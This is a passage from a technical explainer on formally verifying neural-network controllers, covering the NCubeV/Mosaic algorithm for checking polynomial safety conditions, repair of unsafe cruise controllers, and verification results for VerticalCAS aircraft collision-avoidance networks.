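Such a loop is not guaranteed to succeed, because correcting a network in one region changes its weights, which can cause new violations elsewhere. *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025), which also learns a certificate, adds each counterexample to the training data and repeats until the verifier finds no more. If a time limit expires first, the attempt fails.

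Another approach uses the verifier during training. Tools such as α,β-CROWN compute lower bounds over a box of inputs, and *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how to train on such a bound directly. For cruise control, the bound could be on the margin at the end of an interval. If the lower bound for some box of states is −3, training adjusts the weights to raise it, and splits the box if the bound remains too loose. Once the bound is positive, the margin is positive for every state in the box.

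Training a network on bounds also makes it easier to verify. Even a safe network can take a long time to verify if its bounds are loose. Li and colleagues report that on a model of a two-dimensional quadrotor, a controller trained on bounds was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

Chaudhury and colleagues apply a similar idea to closed-loop verification. In every training step, they compute the sets of states that the system can reach and penalise sets that overlap an obstacle or grow too large. Two controllers they trained for a simple vehicle behaved almost identically, but the one trained with the heavier penalty on size had much tighter computed sets. The penalties only encourage safety, so the finished controller still needs verification.

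### Repairing the controller instead

Kresse and colleagues repair unsafe controllers without retraining them. Their method, ReachECO, works on controllers built from lookup tables, which divide the states into finitely many cells and assign one action to each cell. It computes the reachable states step by step. When they include a collision, it searches for another action in the cell where the failure occurred. If no action helps, it goes back a step and repeats the search, since the decision that caused the collision may have come much earlier. It changes only the actions in the affected cells.

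They tested the method on the cruise-control benchmark and compared it with several ways of correcting ReLU networks. The times below are averages over five controllers, except in the REASSURE row, which covers only the 2024 network.

| Method | Result | Time | States with a changed output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO, given the invariant | Certified | 2 s | 8.2% |
| NCubeV with supervised retraining | Certified | 1,760 s | 47.8% |
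| NCubeV with REASSURE patches | No certificate | 88 s | 1.2% |
| STLGym fine-tuning, without the invariant | Still unsafe | 47 s | 41.4% |

Supervised retraining is the method most similar to what Teuber and colleagues did. They trained their network to find better actions through rewards, whereas Kresse and colleagues trained theirs to brake fully in every counterexample region. They could use full braking as the target because the envelope guarantees that it is a correct action in every state of the invariant. They mixed in 100,000 safe examples from the original network to preserve its behaviour, and repeated the process until NCubeV found no counterexample region. Almost half of the outputs changed, but most of the changes must have been small, since the average change was under 4% of full braking.

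REASSURE makes more local repairs by adding small networks that correct the output around the faulty regions. It altered the fewest states, but NCubeV does not support the patched network's structure, so nobody could certify the result. STLGym continues the reinforcement learning with a reward for keeping a larger gap. After 200,000 more steps, none of its five networks was free of collisions in simulation.

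ReachECO's speed is not a fair measure of the repair method alone, because lookup-table controllers are much easier to analyse than ReLU networks and the reachability analysis ran on a powerful graphics processor. Like VerSAILLE's guarantee, ReachECO's holds for all time. In every cruise-control run, the computed set of states eventually stopped growing, which makes it an invariant, so the repaired controllers are always safe from the starting states. Those starting states covered about 96% of the safe states in which the gap was closing.

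In the same experiments, supplying a known invariant made ReachECO much faster. With gaps of up to 30 metres, it took 163 seconds on average when given only the requirement that the cars must not collide, because it had to search several steps back to find the decision that made a crash unavoidable. When Kresse and colleagues supplied the exact stopping-distance invariant, it took 3 seconds and never had to search more than one step ahead.

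## How does NCubeV check polynomial conditions on a network?

The cruise-control query contains squares and products, and its "and"s and "or"s are nested too deeply for a standard network verifier. Mosaic, the algorithm Teuber and colleagues designed for such queries, breaks each one into many smaller queries that a standard verifier can answer, then checks the answers against the original polynomials.

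### Linear constraints in a fixed form

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that existing tools can exactly solve problems in which the network, the input constraints and the output constraints are all piecewise linear. With linear constraints, fixing the on/off state of every unit in a ReLU network leaves only linear inequalities, which a computer can solve quickly. But a term such as v² remains nonlinear even after the verifier fixes every unit's state.

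*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) reports that most verifiers still handle only interval bounds or linear constraints, and names NCubeV as one of the recent exceptions. The VNN-LIB 2.0 grammar of Roy and colleagues can express the whole cruise-control query, but a verifier that reads the format may be unable to solve it.

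The second obstacle is that verifiers take queries with one list of input constraints and a set of alternatives for the outputs. Teuber and colleagues call such a query normalized. It is used to check whether any input in a single region produces an output in at least one of several unsafe sets.

The cruise-control query does not have this form. The monitor accepts an acceleration of zero only if coasting is safe, which depends on the gap p and its rate of change v. An output of zero is therefore a violation in some states but not others, so no single list of unsafe outputs fits every state. Someone has to separate the states where coasting is safe from those where it isn't, and write a list for each group.

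*DNNV* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) presents a tool that automates this kind of rewriting by translating one property into a set of simpler problems that a chosen verifier accepts. If the verifier supports only one type of property, DNNV adds layers to the end of the network to sort its outputs into violations and non-violations. With these translations, the verifiers could run on 74% of existing benchmarks, up from 30%. But DNNV does not support polynomial constraints, and the way it expands a formula can produce an enormous number of problems.

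Mosaic deals with both obstacles in four steps:

1. **Linearize** adds straight-line approximations of each polynomial constraint.
2. **Mosaic**, which shares its name with the whole algorithm, divides the input space into regions and collects the unsafe outputs for each.
3. **Enum** runs a network verifier on each region and lists the counterexample regions.
4. **Filter** checks each counterexample region against the original polynomials.

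If Filter finds a real violation, the network is unsafe. If it finds none in any region, the network is safe.

### Linearize: straight lines around a curve

The lines come from *OVERT* (Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues, 2021), a method for closed-loop verification. *OVERT* replaces the nonlinear equations of a plant with piecewise-linear bounds, then follows the controller and plant for a fixed number of steps. Mosaic uses only *OVERT*'s way of constructing the bounds.

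Take the stopping distance v²/2B with B = 100, which is v²/200, for v from 0 to 100. In the query v is negative while the gap closes, but the square is the same for −v, so mirror images of the lines cover that case. The curve bends upwards. A straight line between two points of the curve therefore lies above it between those points, while a tangent lies below it. Splitting the range at 50 gives these bounds:

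| Range of v | Line above the curve | Line below the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 50 | 0.25v | 0.25v − 3.125 |
| 50 to 100 | 0.75v − 25 | 0.75v − 28.125 |

The upper lines connect the points of the curve at 0, 50 and 100, where the stopping distances are 0, 12.5 and 50 metres. The lower lines touch the curve at 25 and 75. The two bounds are 3.125 metres apart everywhere. With four pieces, the gap would be 0.78 metres, because halving the width of a piece divides the gap by four. Teuber and colleagues illustrate the step with a cruder upper bound, which is a constant 12.5 metres over the first half of the range and 50 metres over the second.

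OVERT chooses the breakpoints to minimize the area between the upper bound and the curve. Sidrane and colleagues show that at the best breakpoint, the slope of the curve equals the slope of the line joining the two neighbouring breakpoints. For x², the slope at x is 2x, and the line joining the points at l and r has slope l + r, so the best breakpoint is the midpoint, (l + r)/2, which is 50 in this example.

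The monitor also contains the product 2ap, and OVERT can only bound functions of one variable. It therefore rewrites products using the identity

`xy = exp(log x + log y)`

which holds for positive numbers. OVERT first shifts and scales each variable into a positive range, then bounds the logarithms and the exponential separately. It also moves every line slightly away from its curve, so that rounding errors in computing the bounds don't push a line across.

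Linearize keeps the polynomial constraint and adds the lines beside it. The invariant contains the constraint p ≥ v²/200. For v between 0 and 50, the additions are

`p ≥ 0.25v → p ≥ v²/200`
`p ≥ v²/200 → p ≥ 0.25v − 3.125`

Both implications are true for every state in this range, so adding them doesn't change which states satisfy the query. It does give a linear tool information about the curve. At a speed of 40 metres per second, the car needs 8 metres to stop. A tool using only the lines can determine that a gap of 10 metres is enough and that a gap of 6 metres is not, but it can't determine whether a gap between 6.875 and 10 metres is enough.

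Mosaic uses the same lines throughout the query to avoid repeated work. Approximating the constraint separately in each part of the query would be simpler, but the verifier could then explore the same region twice. Suppose one part requires the constraint to be true and another requires it to be false. The first would have to cover all gaps above the lower line, and the second all gaps below the upper line, so the verifier would explore the strip between the lines twice. With many constraints, the number of such repetitions can grow exponentially.

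The verifier needs limits on every variable because no finite set of straight lines stays above v² for all v. The approximation works only within a range, such as −200 to 200 in the cruise-control check.

OVERT writes a bound with several pieces as a formula containing max and min, but the next step needs plain linear inequalities. If the pieces depend on one variable, NCubeV splits the constraint at the breakpoint. If they depend on several, it replaces the maximum with a single linear expression that is never smaller. For max(x, y) with x and y between 0 and 1, that expression is (x + y)/2 + 1/2. It is exact when one variable is 1 and the other is 0, but when both are 0 it gives 1/2 instead of 0. The replacement makes the approximation looser but never causes NCubeV to miss a violation.

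### Mosaic: dividing the input space into tiles

After Linearize, the query is a long formula of inequalities joined by "and", "or" and "not". The usual method for searching such a formula, DPLL(T), combines two solvers. The first, a SAT solver, treats each inequality as simply true or false and proposes a combination that would satisfy the formula. The second checks whether any values of the variables fit that combination. If the proposal includes both v < 10 and v > 50, the second solver rejects it, and the SAT solver looks for another.

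Using DPLL(T) directly makes the network verifier repeat work. Each combination it finds specifies a region of inputs and one set of unsafe outputs. Suppose a query has three input regions, two with three unsafe sets each and one with two. DPLL(T) turns this into eight problems. Many verifiers solve such a problem by computing every output the network can produce from the region and then comparing the result with the unsafe set. The computation is the same for every unsafe set of a region, but the verifier would do it eight times instead of three.

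Mosaic uses two nested searches instead. The outer search finds an arithmetically possible combination and keeps only its linear constraints on the inputs. These constraints define one region, which Teuber and colleagues call an azulejo, after the Portuguese word for a tile. The inner search holds this region fixed and collects every set of unsafe outputs possible there. This produces one normalized query per region, so the example above needs three queries instead of eight. Mosaic stores the polynomial constraints separately for Filter, since the network verifier can't use them.

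No two tiles overlap. Each tile assigns true or false to each inequality in the same list, so two different tiles disagree on at least one inequality, and no input can make that inequality both true and false. Teuber and colleagues also prove that the tile queries, together with their stored polynomial constraints, have exactly the same solutions as the original query, so the tiles leave no solution out.

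They couldn't measure how much this saves by running DNNV, because it doesn't accept nonlinear constraints. Instead, they estimated how many combinations satisfy the logical structure of each query, which is an upper limit on how many an expansion like DNNV's could generate. The table compares cruise control with two of the eight collision-avoidance queries, the ones with the fewest and the most combinations.

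| Query | Logically possible combinations | Also arithmetically possible | Queries for the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 2,400 | 86 | 20 |
| Collision avoidance, fewest combinations | 88.9 million | 10,400 | 1,800 |
| Collision avoidance, most combinations | 39 trillion | 66,700 | 19,000 |

Most of the reduction comes from ruling out combinations that are arithmetically impossible. In the last row, only about one combination in 600 million is possible. Grouping the remaining combinations by tile reduces their number by a further factor of 3.5.

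DNNV expands the formula first, so it would have to generate impossible combinations before it could discard them. NCubeV alternates between a SAT solver and an arithmetic solver as it builds each combination. When the arithmetic solver finds a conflict, it returns the inequalities that caused it, and the SAT solver then avoids every combination that contains them. NCubeV needed about 78,500 arithmetic checks for the query with 39 trillion combinations.

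### Enum: listing the counterexample regions

NCubeV passes each tile, which is a polytope (a region with flat sides), to nnenum, an existing verifier for ReLU networks. Nnenum follows the polytope through the network layer by layer. Whenever a unit is on for some inputs in the polytope and off for others, nnenum cuts the polytope in two. Each final piece has a single on/off pattern, so the network is a linear map on that piece.

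The pieces whose outputs overlap an unsafe set are the counterexample regions, and NCubeV uses nnenum to find all of them.

A small cruise controller shows what such a region looks like. Let the network have one hidden unit and output

`a = max(0, −v)`

so that it brakes harder the faster the gap closes. The unit is on while the gap closes and off while it opens. The network therefore has two pieces, with a = −v on the first and a = 0 on the second. If nnenum finds a violation while the gap is closing, the counterexample region is the part of the tile where v is negative, together with the map a = −v.

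Mosaic can also work with verifiers that return only one bad input at a time. It records which units are on for that input. This pattern determines the whole polytope around the input where the network applies the same linear map. Mosaic excludes this polytope from the query and runs the verifier again. Since a network has finitely many patterns, this process ends. Any complete verifier for linear queries can therefore replace nnenum, and a faster verifier makes Mosaic faster.

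### Filter: checking the original polynomials

The network verifier works with the lines instead of the curves, so some of the regions it reports are spurious, meaning they contain no real violation. Checking only the input that the verifier returned would not be enough to recognise a spurious region.

Suppose the verifier returns p = 7 and v = −40 for the small controller. The car needs 8 metres to stop and has only 7, so this state is outside the invariant and the network's decision there is irrelevant. But the same region contains p = 9 and v = −40, which is inside the invariant, and the network's decision there might be wrong. Filter therefore examines the entire region at once, because discarding the region based on the first input could hide a real violation, while discarding only that input would leave infinitely many others to check.

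It does so by substituting the region's linear map into the polynomial constraints. With T = 0.1 and B = 100, the main test in the monitor is

`200(p + 0.1v + 0.005a) > (v + 0.1a)²`

Since a is −v in this region, the test becomes

`200p + 19v > 0.81v²`

The monitor's further condition holds automatically, because the gap is still closing at the end of the interval. For closing speeds above 0 and below 100 metres per second, the network neither coasts nor brakes fully, so this test decides whether its action is permitted. Filter therefore has to find out whether the region contains a state that satisfies

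`200p ≥ v² ∧ 200p + 19v ≤ 0.81v²`

The first part requires the state to be inside the invariant, and the second requires the network to violate the monitor. The state p = 9 and v = −40 satisfies both, since 1,800 is at least 1,600 and 1,040 is at most 1,296. After a tenth of a second, the gap is 5.2 metres and the car is closing it at 36 metres per second. Stopping from that speed takes 6.48 metres, so the violation is real and the network is unsafe.

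NCubeV gives these questions to Z3, an SMT solver, which searches for values that satisfy a logical formula containing arithmetic. The formula above has only two variables because the network has two inputs. It would still have two if the network had thousands of units, since the linear map already summarises what they do in this region.

Other regions are harmless. For example, a region may have closing speeds between 39 and 41 metres per second and gaps that are always below 7.5 metres. Stopping from these speeds takes at least 7.6 metres, so the whole region is outside the invariant. The lines alone do not exclude it, because at 40 metres per second they rule out only gaps below 6.875 metres. Filter finds no solution in the region and discards it.

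Such regions are common. When NCubeV checked the larger cruise-control network, Filter discarded between 1,306 and 5,658 of them, depending on the approximation. One of the collision-avoidance networks could not have passed without Filter.

### Why the verdict is exact

A verdict of "safe" is always right because Mosaic detects every network that has a violation. Suppose some input within the range is a violation, meaning that it satisfies the query. Linearize doesn't change the query's solutions, so the input is still a solution after the first step. The tiles preserve all solutions, so one of them contains the input, which satisfies that tile's linear constraints. Enum lists every region with a linear violation in that tile, and one of those regions contains the input. Filter checks that region against the original polynomials and can't discard it, because the input is a solution.

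An "unsafe" verdict is correct because Mosaic returns it only when a region contains an input that satisfies the original query. Mosaic also always reaches a verdict, because it has finitely many regions to check and can decide each one. A query has finitely many inequalities, so there are finitely many tiles, and the network has finitely many units, so each tile contains finitely many regions. Each check Filter makes is a question in ordinary real arithmetic, which an algorithm can decide.

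This argument does not depend on the quality of the lines, so poor lines produce more spurious regions and more work for Filter but do not change the verdict.

The argument depends on the network being piecewise linear. A typical sigmoid network is not linear on any region, so Mosaic would have no polytope to exclude around a bad input, and Filter would have no linear map to substitute. Substituting the network's own formula would bring back the exponentials, for which no general decision procedure is known.

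The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic and unlimited time. A real solver can stop without an answer on a difficult region, and rounding errors in the network verifier are a separate risk.

### What the check costs

Let M be the number of inequalities in the query, N the number of ReLU units and I the number of network inputs. Teuber and colleagues give a worst-case running time for Mosaic that grows like

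`2^(M + N + 2^I)`

The alternative is a direct encoding, with a variable for every unit, which goes to cylindrical algebraic decomposition, the standard procedure for real arithmetic. Because that procedure is doubly exponential in the number of variables, the worst case is then

`2^(M + 2^(N + I))`

For a network with ten units and two inputs, and a query with ten inequalities, the first bound is 2²⁴, or about 17 million. The second is 2⁴¹⁰⁶, a number with more than 1,200 digits. These figures leave out constant factors and assume that the degree of the polynomials is fixed, so they don't predict running times. But the number of units matters far less in Mosaic, because it no longer appears in the upper exponent.

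The number of inputs is still a limitation. This is acceptable for a cruise controller that takes two numbers as input, but it would be a serious problem for one that takes a camera image.

In practice, checks take far less work than the worst case because most units don't change state within a given tile and most tiles contain few violations. The larger cruise-control network has 256 units and therefore about 10⁷⁷ possible on/off patterns, but NCubeV analysed it in minutes.

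More accurate lines should produce fewer spurious regions, which might make the check faster. Teuber and colleagues tested this with three settings of OVERT, where a higher number means more line segments per curve. They also ran the check without any lines.

| OVERT setting | Smaller network | Larger network | Larger network, retrained | Spurious regions in the larger network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
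| No lines | 65 s | 228 s | 277 s | 5,658 |
| 1 | 47 s | 87 s | 124 s | 1,889 |
| 2 | 53 s | 300 s | 70 s | 5,604 |
| 3 | 92 s | 139 s | 102 s | 1,306 |

The coarsest lines were better than none for all three networks, but finer lines had mixed effects. Going from setting 1 to setting 2 more than tripled the checking time for the larger network but almost halved it for the retrained network.

Teuber and colleagues suspect two causes. More segments create more tiles, and each tile requires its own query. NCubeV also has to remove the max and min terms from OVERT's bounds, which can make a bound with more segments looser than one with fewer. At setting 2 on the larger network, Filter discarded almost as many spurious regions as it did without any lines. This suggests that the second cause was important there, since the lines had excluded very little. Because of these mixed results, Teuber and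 colleagues concentrated on setting 1 in the rest of their analysis.

### Other ways to check nonlinear conditions

The simplest alternative is to give the whole network and query to an SMT solver. This is exact, but it is impractical for all but small networks because the solver has to reason about every unit together with the polynomials.

A second approach replaces the original problem with an easier one. In *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) define a class of nonlinear properties that they can check through a convex relaxation. They checked, for example, whether a network's predictions of a physical system conserved energy. A relaxation enlarges the set of possible solutions, and a convex one gives it a shape that optimisation software can search reliably. The network passes if the enlarged set contains no violation, but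 any violation found there may exist only because of the enlargement. Filter resolves the same uncertainty in Mosaic after Enum, but this approach has no equivalent step.

The third approach makes the polynomials part of the network. A verifier such as α,β-CROWN works on a graph of operations and handles them the same way whether they belong to the controller or to the condition. An engineer can therefore add nodes that compute the squares and products, so that the graph outputs a single number that is positive when the condition holds. Li and colleagues explain that α,β-CROWN then compares its bounds on this number with zero, and that switching to another property usually means changing a few lines of code.

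This approach can handle functions that Mosaic can't, since Mosaic accepts only polynomials. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) extends α,β-CROWN to trigonometric functions and uses it to prove that controllers bring a system to a target state and keep it there.

The disadvantage appears when the true value is close to zero. As *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains, verifiers make up for loose bounds by splitting the inputs or the on/off states of units. For a ReLU network with linear constraints, fixing the states of enough units leaves a problem the verifier can solve exactly. A squared term is still nonlinear after the units are fixed, so the verifier has to keep dividing the inputs to tighten its bounds. In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, the number to be bounded approaches zero near the target state, and the modified verifier divides the inputs more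 finely there.

In cruise control, the margin 2Bp − v² is zero along the edge of the invariant. If the gap is closing there, even full braking only keeps the margin at zero, so a lower bound that is slightly too low is negative. Dividing the inputs reduces this error but does not remove it. An engineer can avoid the problem by leaving out a thin strip along the edge, but the safety theorem requires the check to cover the entire invariant. Mosaic can include the edge because Filter compares the polynomials themselves.

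## What did the method show about collision-avoidance networks for aircraft?

Teuber and colleagues trained their own networks for cruise control, but for a harder test they used networks and an envelope that other researchers had published. The published networks advise pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close.

### The networks and the table they replace

ACAS X is a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to succeed the one now on large aircraft. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues describe how it works in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016). The system looks up the current encounter in a large table that scores every possible advisory, and issues the advisory with the highest score. The table is computed beforehand by dynamic programming, which subtracts many points for a near collision and a few for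 an alert, so the system is meant to keep aircraft apart without alerting pilots unnecessarily.

The collision-avoidance table is too big for the limited memory of certified avionics, but a neural network can approximate it in far less space. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, compressed a 1.22-gigabyte table into nine small networks that take up 103 kilobytes. The networks' advisories matched the table's 94.9% of the time. Whether the mismatches matter depends on the situations in which they occur.

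The networks in this case study belong to VerticalCAS, an open-source system. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues based it loosely on an early ACAS X prototype in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019). It is a research model that will never fly on real aircraft, so a flaw in its networks is not evidence of a flaw in ACAS X. Researchers still use it as a test case, for example in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026).

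VerticalCAS describes an encounter by five quantities: the intruder's height relative to the pilot's aircraft, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, the time τ until they are too close horizontally, and the previous advisory. It has nine advisories. "Clear of conflict" requires no action. "Do not climb" and "do not descend" each rule out one direction, and two more require a climb or descent of at least 1,500 feet per minute. The last four are strengthened versions that require harder acceleration and a rate of at least 1,500 or 2,500 feet per minute.

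Each previous advisory has its own network. Each network has six hidden layers of 45 ReLU units, takes the other four quantities as inputs and outputs nine scores.

The system is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Teuber and colleagues join the two conditions with "or", but the envelope they reuse requires both at once.

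### What the envelope permits

At every decision, the envelope of Jeannin and colleagues permits the system to keep the current advisory or switch to any advisory that prevents every near mid-air collision even if the pilot follows it forever. The pilot may comply in any way the advisory allows, such as climbing at 4,000 feet per minute after "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". The proof assumes that the aircraft fly head-on at a constant closing speed and that the pilot reacts immediately. This version of the model excludes "clear of conflict".

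The conditions contain squared terms for the same reason as in cruise control. If an aircraft is descending at 20 feet per second when its pilot receives an advisory to climb, and it accelerates upwards at a quarter of g, it sinks another 25 feet before the descent stops. To be more than 100 feet below the aircraft at that moment, an intruder passing underneath must be more than 125 feet below the height at which the pilot received the advisory.

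### Turning a choice among advisories into arithmetic

A cruise controller outputs an acceleration, which the monitor can use directly. These networks output nine scores, y₁ to y₉, and the monitor needs to know which advisory they produce. The system issues advisory i when its score is the largest:

`y₁ ≤ yᵢ ∧ y₂ ≤ yᵢ ∧ … ∧ y₉ ≤ yᵢ`

All of these comparisons are linear, so a network verifier can handle them. The verifier searches for a state inside the invariant and an advisory i such that yᵢ is the largest score and the envelope forbids i. For example, one part of the query for the "do not climb" network is to find a state in which "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more" has the highest score even though such a climb would end in a near collision.

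This encoding could create a lot of unnecessary work, because Mosaic splits a query by deciding whether each inequality is true or false. Nine scores form 36 pairs, and deciding all 36 comparisons fixes the complete order of the scores, one of 362,880 possible orders. But the order of the losing scores doesn't affect the advisory, and each winner is shared by 40,320 orders. NCubeV uses symmetry elimination to treat all orders with the same winner as one case, in which only the eight comparisons with the winner matter, so at most nine cases remain.

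The queries were still much larger than the one for cruise control. Teuber and colleagues report formulas with up to 112 different inequalities, nested up to nine levels deep.

### Two networks passed and six failed

Teuber and colleagues checked the eight networks for previous advisories other than "clear of conflict". They assumed that the intruder flies level, and covered relative heights of up to 8,000 feet, vertical speeds of up to 100 feet per second and values of τ from 6 to 40 seconds.

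| Previous advisory | Verdict | Time to first counterexample | Time for whole check | Counterexample regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | – | 0.31 h | 0 |
| Do not descend | Safe | – | 0.26 h | 0 |
| Descend, at least 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 0.21 h | up to 5.5 h | up to 49,428 |
| Climb, at least 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 0.26 h | up to 5.5 h | up to 49,428 |
| Strengthen descent, at least 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 0.65 h | 3.73 h | 5,360 |
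| Strengthen climb, at least 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 0.13 h | 4.16 h | 11,280 |
| Strengthen descent, at least 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 0.17 h | 3.06 h | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb, at least 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 0.50 h | 4.37 h | 7,846 |

One counterexample is enough to show that a network is unsafe, and NCubeV found the first in 8 to 39 minutes. It spent the remaining hours listing every region that contains a violation.

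### A reversal six seconds before a collision

Teuber and colleagues publish an example of a near collision for each of the six failed networks. In one example, the intruder is flying level and the previous advisory was to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The network reverses this and issues an advisory to strengthen the descent to at least 1,500 feet per minute. Six seconds later, the aircraft are in a near mid-air collision.

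An example with illustrative numbers shows how a reversal can cause this. Suppose the aircraft is climbing at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second), and the intruder will pass in six seconds, 60 feet below the aircraft's present height. If the pilot keeps climbing at that rate, the aircraft gains 150 feet and passes 210 feet above the intruder.

If the pilot obeys the new advisory and accelerates downwards at a third of g, the aircraft keeps rising for 2.3 seconds and gains 29 feet. It returns to its original height after 4.7 seconds, descending at 25 feet per second, and by then most of the available time has passed. When the intruder arrives, the aircraft is 33 feet below its original height and only 27 feet above the intruder.

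Four of the other five published examples are also reversals, such as a strengthened climb straight after an advisory to descend.

Here, "unsafe" means that an advisory leads to a near collision if nothing corrects it in time. The real system can change its advice every second, so some of the regions in the table may be harmless in practice. When Jeannin and colleagues showed the ACAS X designers an analysis based on this envelope, the designers considered some of the counterexamples false alarms.

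### What the two proofs leave out

The two "safe" verdicts also don't cover the "clear of conflict" advisory, so a network that wrongly tells the pilot that no action is needed can still pass. This omission is serious because when Julian and colleagues searched networks of the same design for unsafe advisories, "clear of conflict" accounted for 2,605 of the 3,957 counterexamples they found, or about two thirds.

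The proofs also don't cover new advisories issued in the final six seconds, because the check stops at τ = 6. The score table tends to recommend "clear of conflict" when a collision has become unavoidable, so VerticalCAS uses the advisory for τ = 6 whenever less time remains.

The most restrictive assumption is that the intruder flies level. Teuber and colleagues also ran a partial search with climbing or descending intruders and found near collisions for both networks that had passed. In one published example, the network advises a climb of at least 1,500 feet per minute right after advising "do not climb".

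These examples depend on how one reads the advisory. The envelope's equations track the vertical speed of one aircraft relative to the other, so "climb at 1,500 feet per minute" could mean relative to the intruder or in absolute terms. The two meanings differ unless the intruder flies level. The published examples use the relative meaning, but a pilot reading an instrument would presumably use the absolute one. The examples show that the proofs do not extend to climbing or descending intruders under the relative meaning, but they do not show whether the proofs extend to them under the absolute meaning.

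### Why one proof needed the exact filter

NCubeV could prove the "do not climb" network safe only by checking the original polynomials in its last step, Filter. The straight-line approximations alone left some counterexamples, all of which were spurious.

This is unsurprising given the size of the approximation error. An aircraft climbing at v feet per second that slows its climb at a quarter of g rises another v²/16.1 feet before leveling off. At 50 feet per second, that is 155 feet. Approximating the formula with a single straight line for speeds from 0 to 100 feet per second would give 311 feet. The error is 156 feet, more than the 100 feet of vertical separation that the system is meant to protect. Using more, shorter lines reduces the error, but a network can still switch between advisories within the remaining gap.

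Julian and colleagues had relied on such approximations, which they built by hand for this particular system. They started from a less strict condition that Jeannin and colleagues had also developed, under which an advisory is "safeable" if the system can still prevent a collision by issuing a stronger or opposite advisory one second later. They looked for states in which the network gives an advisory that is not safeable even though a safeable one exists.

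To make these regions suitable for Reluplex, an early network verifier, the researchers divided the vertical speeds into 100 ranges, replaced the curved boundaries with straight segments and cut the result into thin slices. This produced 42,032 queries, which took 11 hours to run on nine parallel threads. Reluplex returned only one bad input for each failed query, so the 3,957 counterexamples show points where the networks fail but not how far the failures extend.

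Even without counting "clear of conflict", Julian and colleagues found 117 counterexamples for the "do not climb" network and 200 for the "do not descend" network. These do not contradict the later proofs, because Julian and colleagues searched every state in which some advisory could still prevent a collision, while VerSAILLE needs to check only the states inside the envelope's invariant.

They also found that their condition was impossible to satisfy in some places. Where the region in which climbing is unsafe touches the region in which descending is unsafe, the network has to switch advisories at exactly the right point, and a network that approximates a table will always miss that point slightly. Teuber and colleagues' envelope avoids this problem because it always permits the system to keep its current advisory.

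### Other attempts to verify collision avoidance

Genin, Papusha and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, simplified the problem further to a two-dimensional game in which an intruder actively tries to hit the other aircraft. That aircraft's network has two layers of 16 units and outputs a vertical acceleration. They divided the states into small cubes and approximated the safety condition by a constant in each one. About 185,000 cubes were critical, meaning that the next action decides whether the aircraft stays safe. Z3 proved the network safe in only 21,400 of them and found counterexamples in over 90% of the rest. But only 9.9% of randomly sampled scenarios ever entered a critical cube.

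Julian and Kochenderfer proved a closed-loop guarantee that aircraft using their smaller networks stay apart if the intruder flies level and the pilot's acceleration remains within set limits. They used network verifiers to find which advisories the networks could issue in each part of the state space, then followed every way in which an encounter could develop. Unlike the proofs by Teuber and colleagues, this one covers the "clear of conflict" advisory. A time limit is less of a drawback here than in cruise control, because an encounter between two aircraft is over within a minute or so. However, the guarantee no longer held once they relaxed the acceleration limits far enough. For networks based on VerticalCAS, *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) instead gives a guarantee about the probability of a collision, which depends on a model of how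 likely each manoeuvre is.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, studied the ACAS Xu networks, which advise turns. They rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks. This made the number of possible inputs finite, so they could run the networks on each relevant input without analysing the layers. They then worked backwards from every possible collision, one second at a time, to see whether the aircraft could have started a safe distance apart.

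The method usually found a collision within a minute. The original networks also failed when these encounters were replayed without rounding, even with perfect sensors and an intruder flying in a straight line. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the system turned it back in. Random simulation rarely finds such cases. Among 1.5 million simulated encounters at the same altitude, an average of 17 ended in a near collision. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07.

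Bak and Tran proved safety for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases. It applies to the system with rounding, so an operator would have to install the rounding step to benefit from it. It also checks for collisions only once per second. If two aircraft approach head-on, each at 1,000 feet per second, the distance between them shrinks by 2,000 feet between checks. The danger zone is only 1,000 feet across, so they could pass through it undetected.

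## Why did controllers that passed simulation fail verification?

Besides the cruise controllers, Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind. For the envelope, they took an existing model that treats the flight as a game against the wind, translated it into dL and proved it safe there. They then trained the network for 1.4 million steps in wind that varied uniformly at random. In a test of 30,000 steps, the airship never crashed.

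After this result, they expected the network to be safe or nearly safe. But when they checked it for obstacles with a circumference of 40, NCubeV reported potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. The test missed the problem because these actions cause a crash only under particular sequences of gusts, which random wind almost never produces.

Suppose a crash requires the wind to stay in the worst tenth of its range for eight steps in a row. If the simulator draws the wind independently at every step, the chance that such a sequence starts at any given step is one in 100 million. A test of 30,000 steps has about a 0.03% chance of containing one. The proof has to cover this sequence however unlikely it is. Outdoors, the sequence may not be unlikely, since real gusts can last several seconds.

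The regions are only "potentially" unsafe because of a time limit. The Filter step checks regions against the original polynomials, using a solver with a four-second timeout. When the solver timed out, the region stayed on the list without a verdict. After 4.1 hours, NCubeV had listed every region that could contain a violation and confirmed 72 of them. The network therefore violates the envelope, but nobody knows how much of the listed area is unsafe.

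### The highway problem

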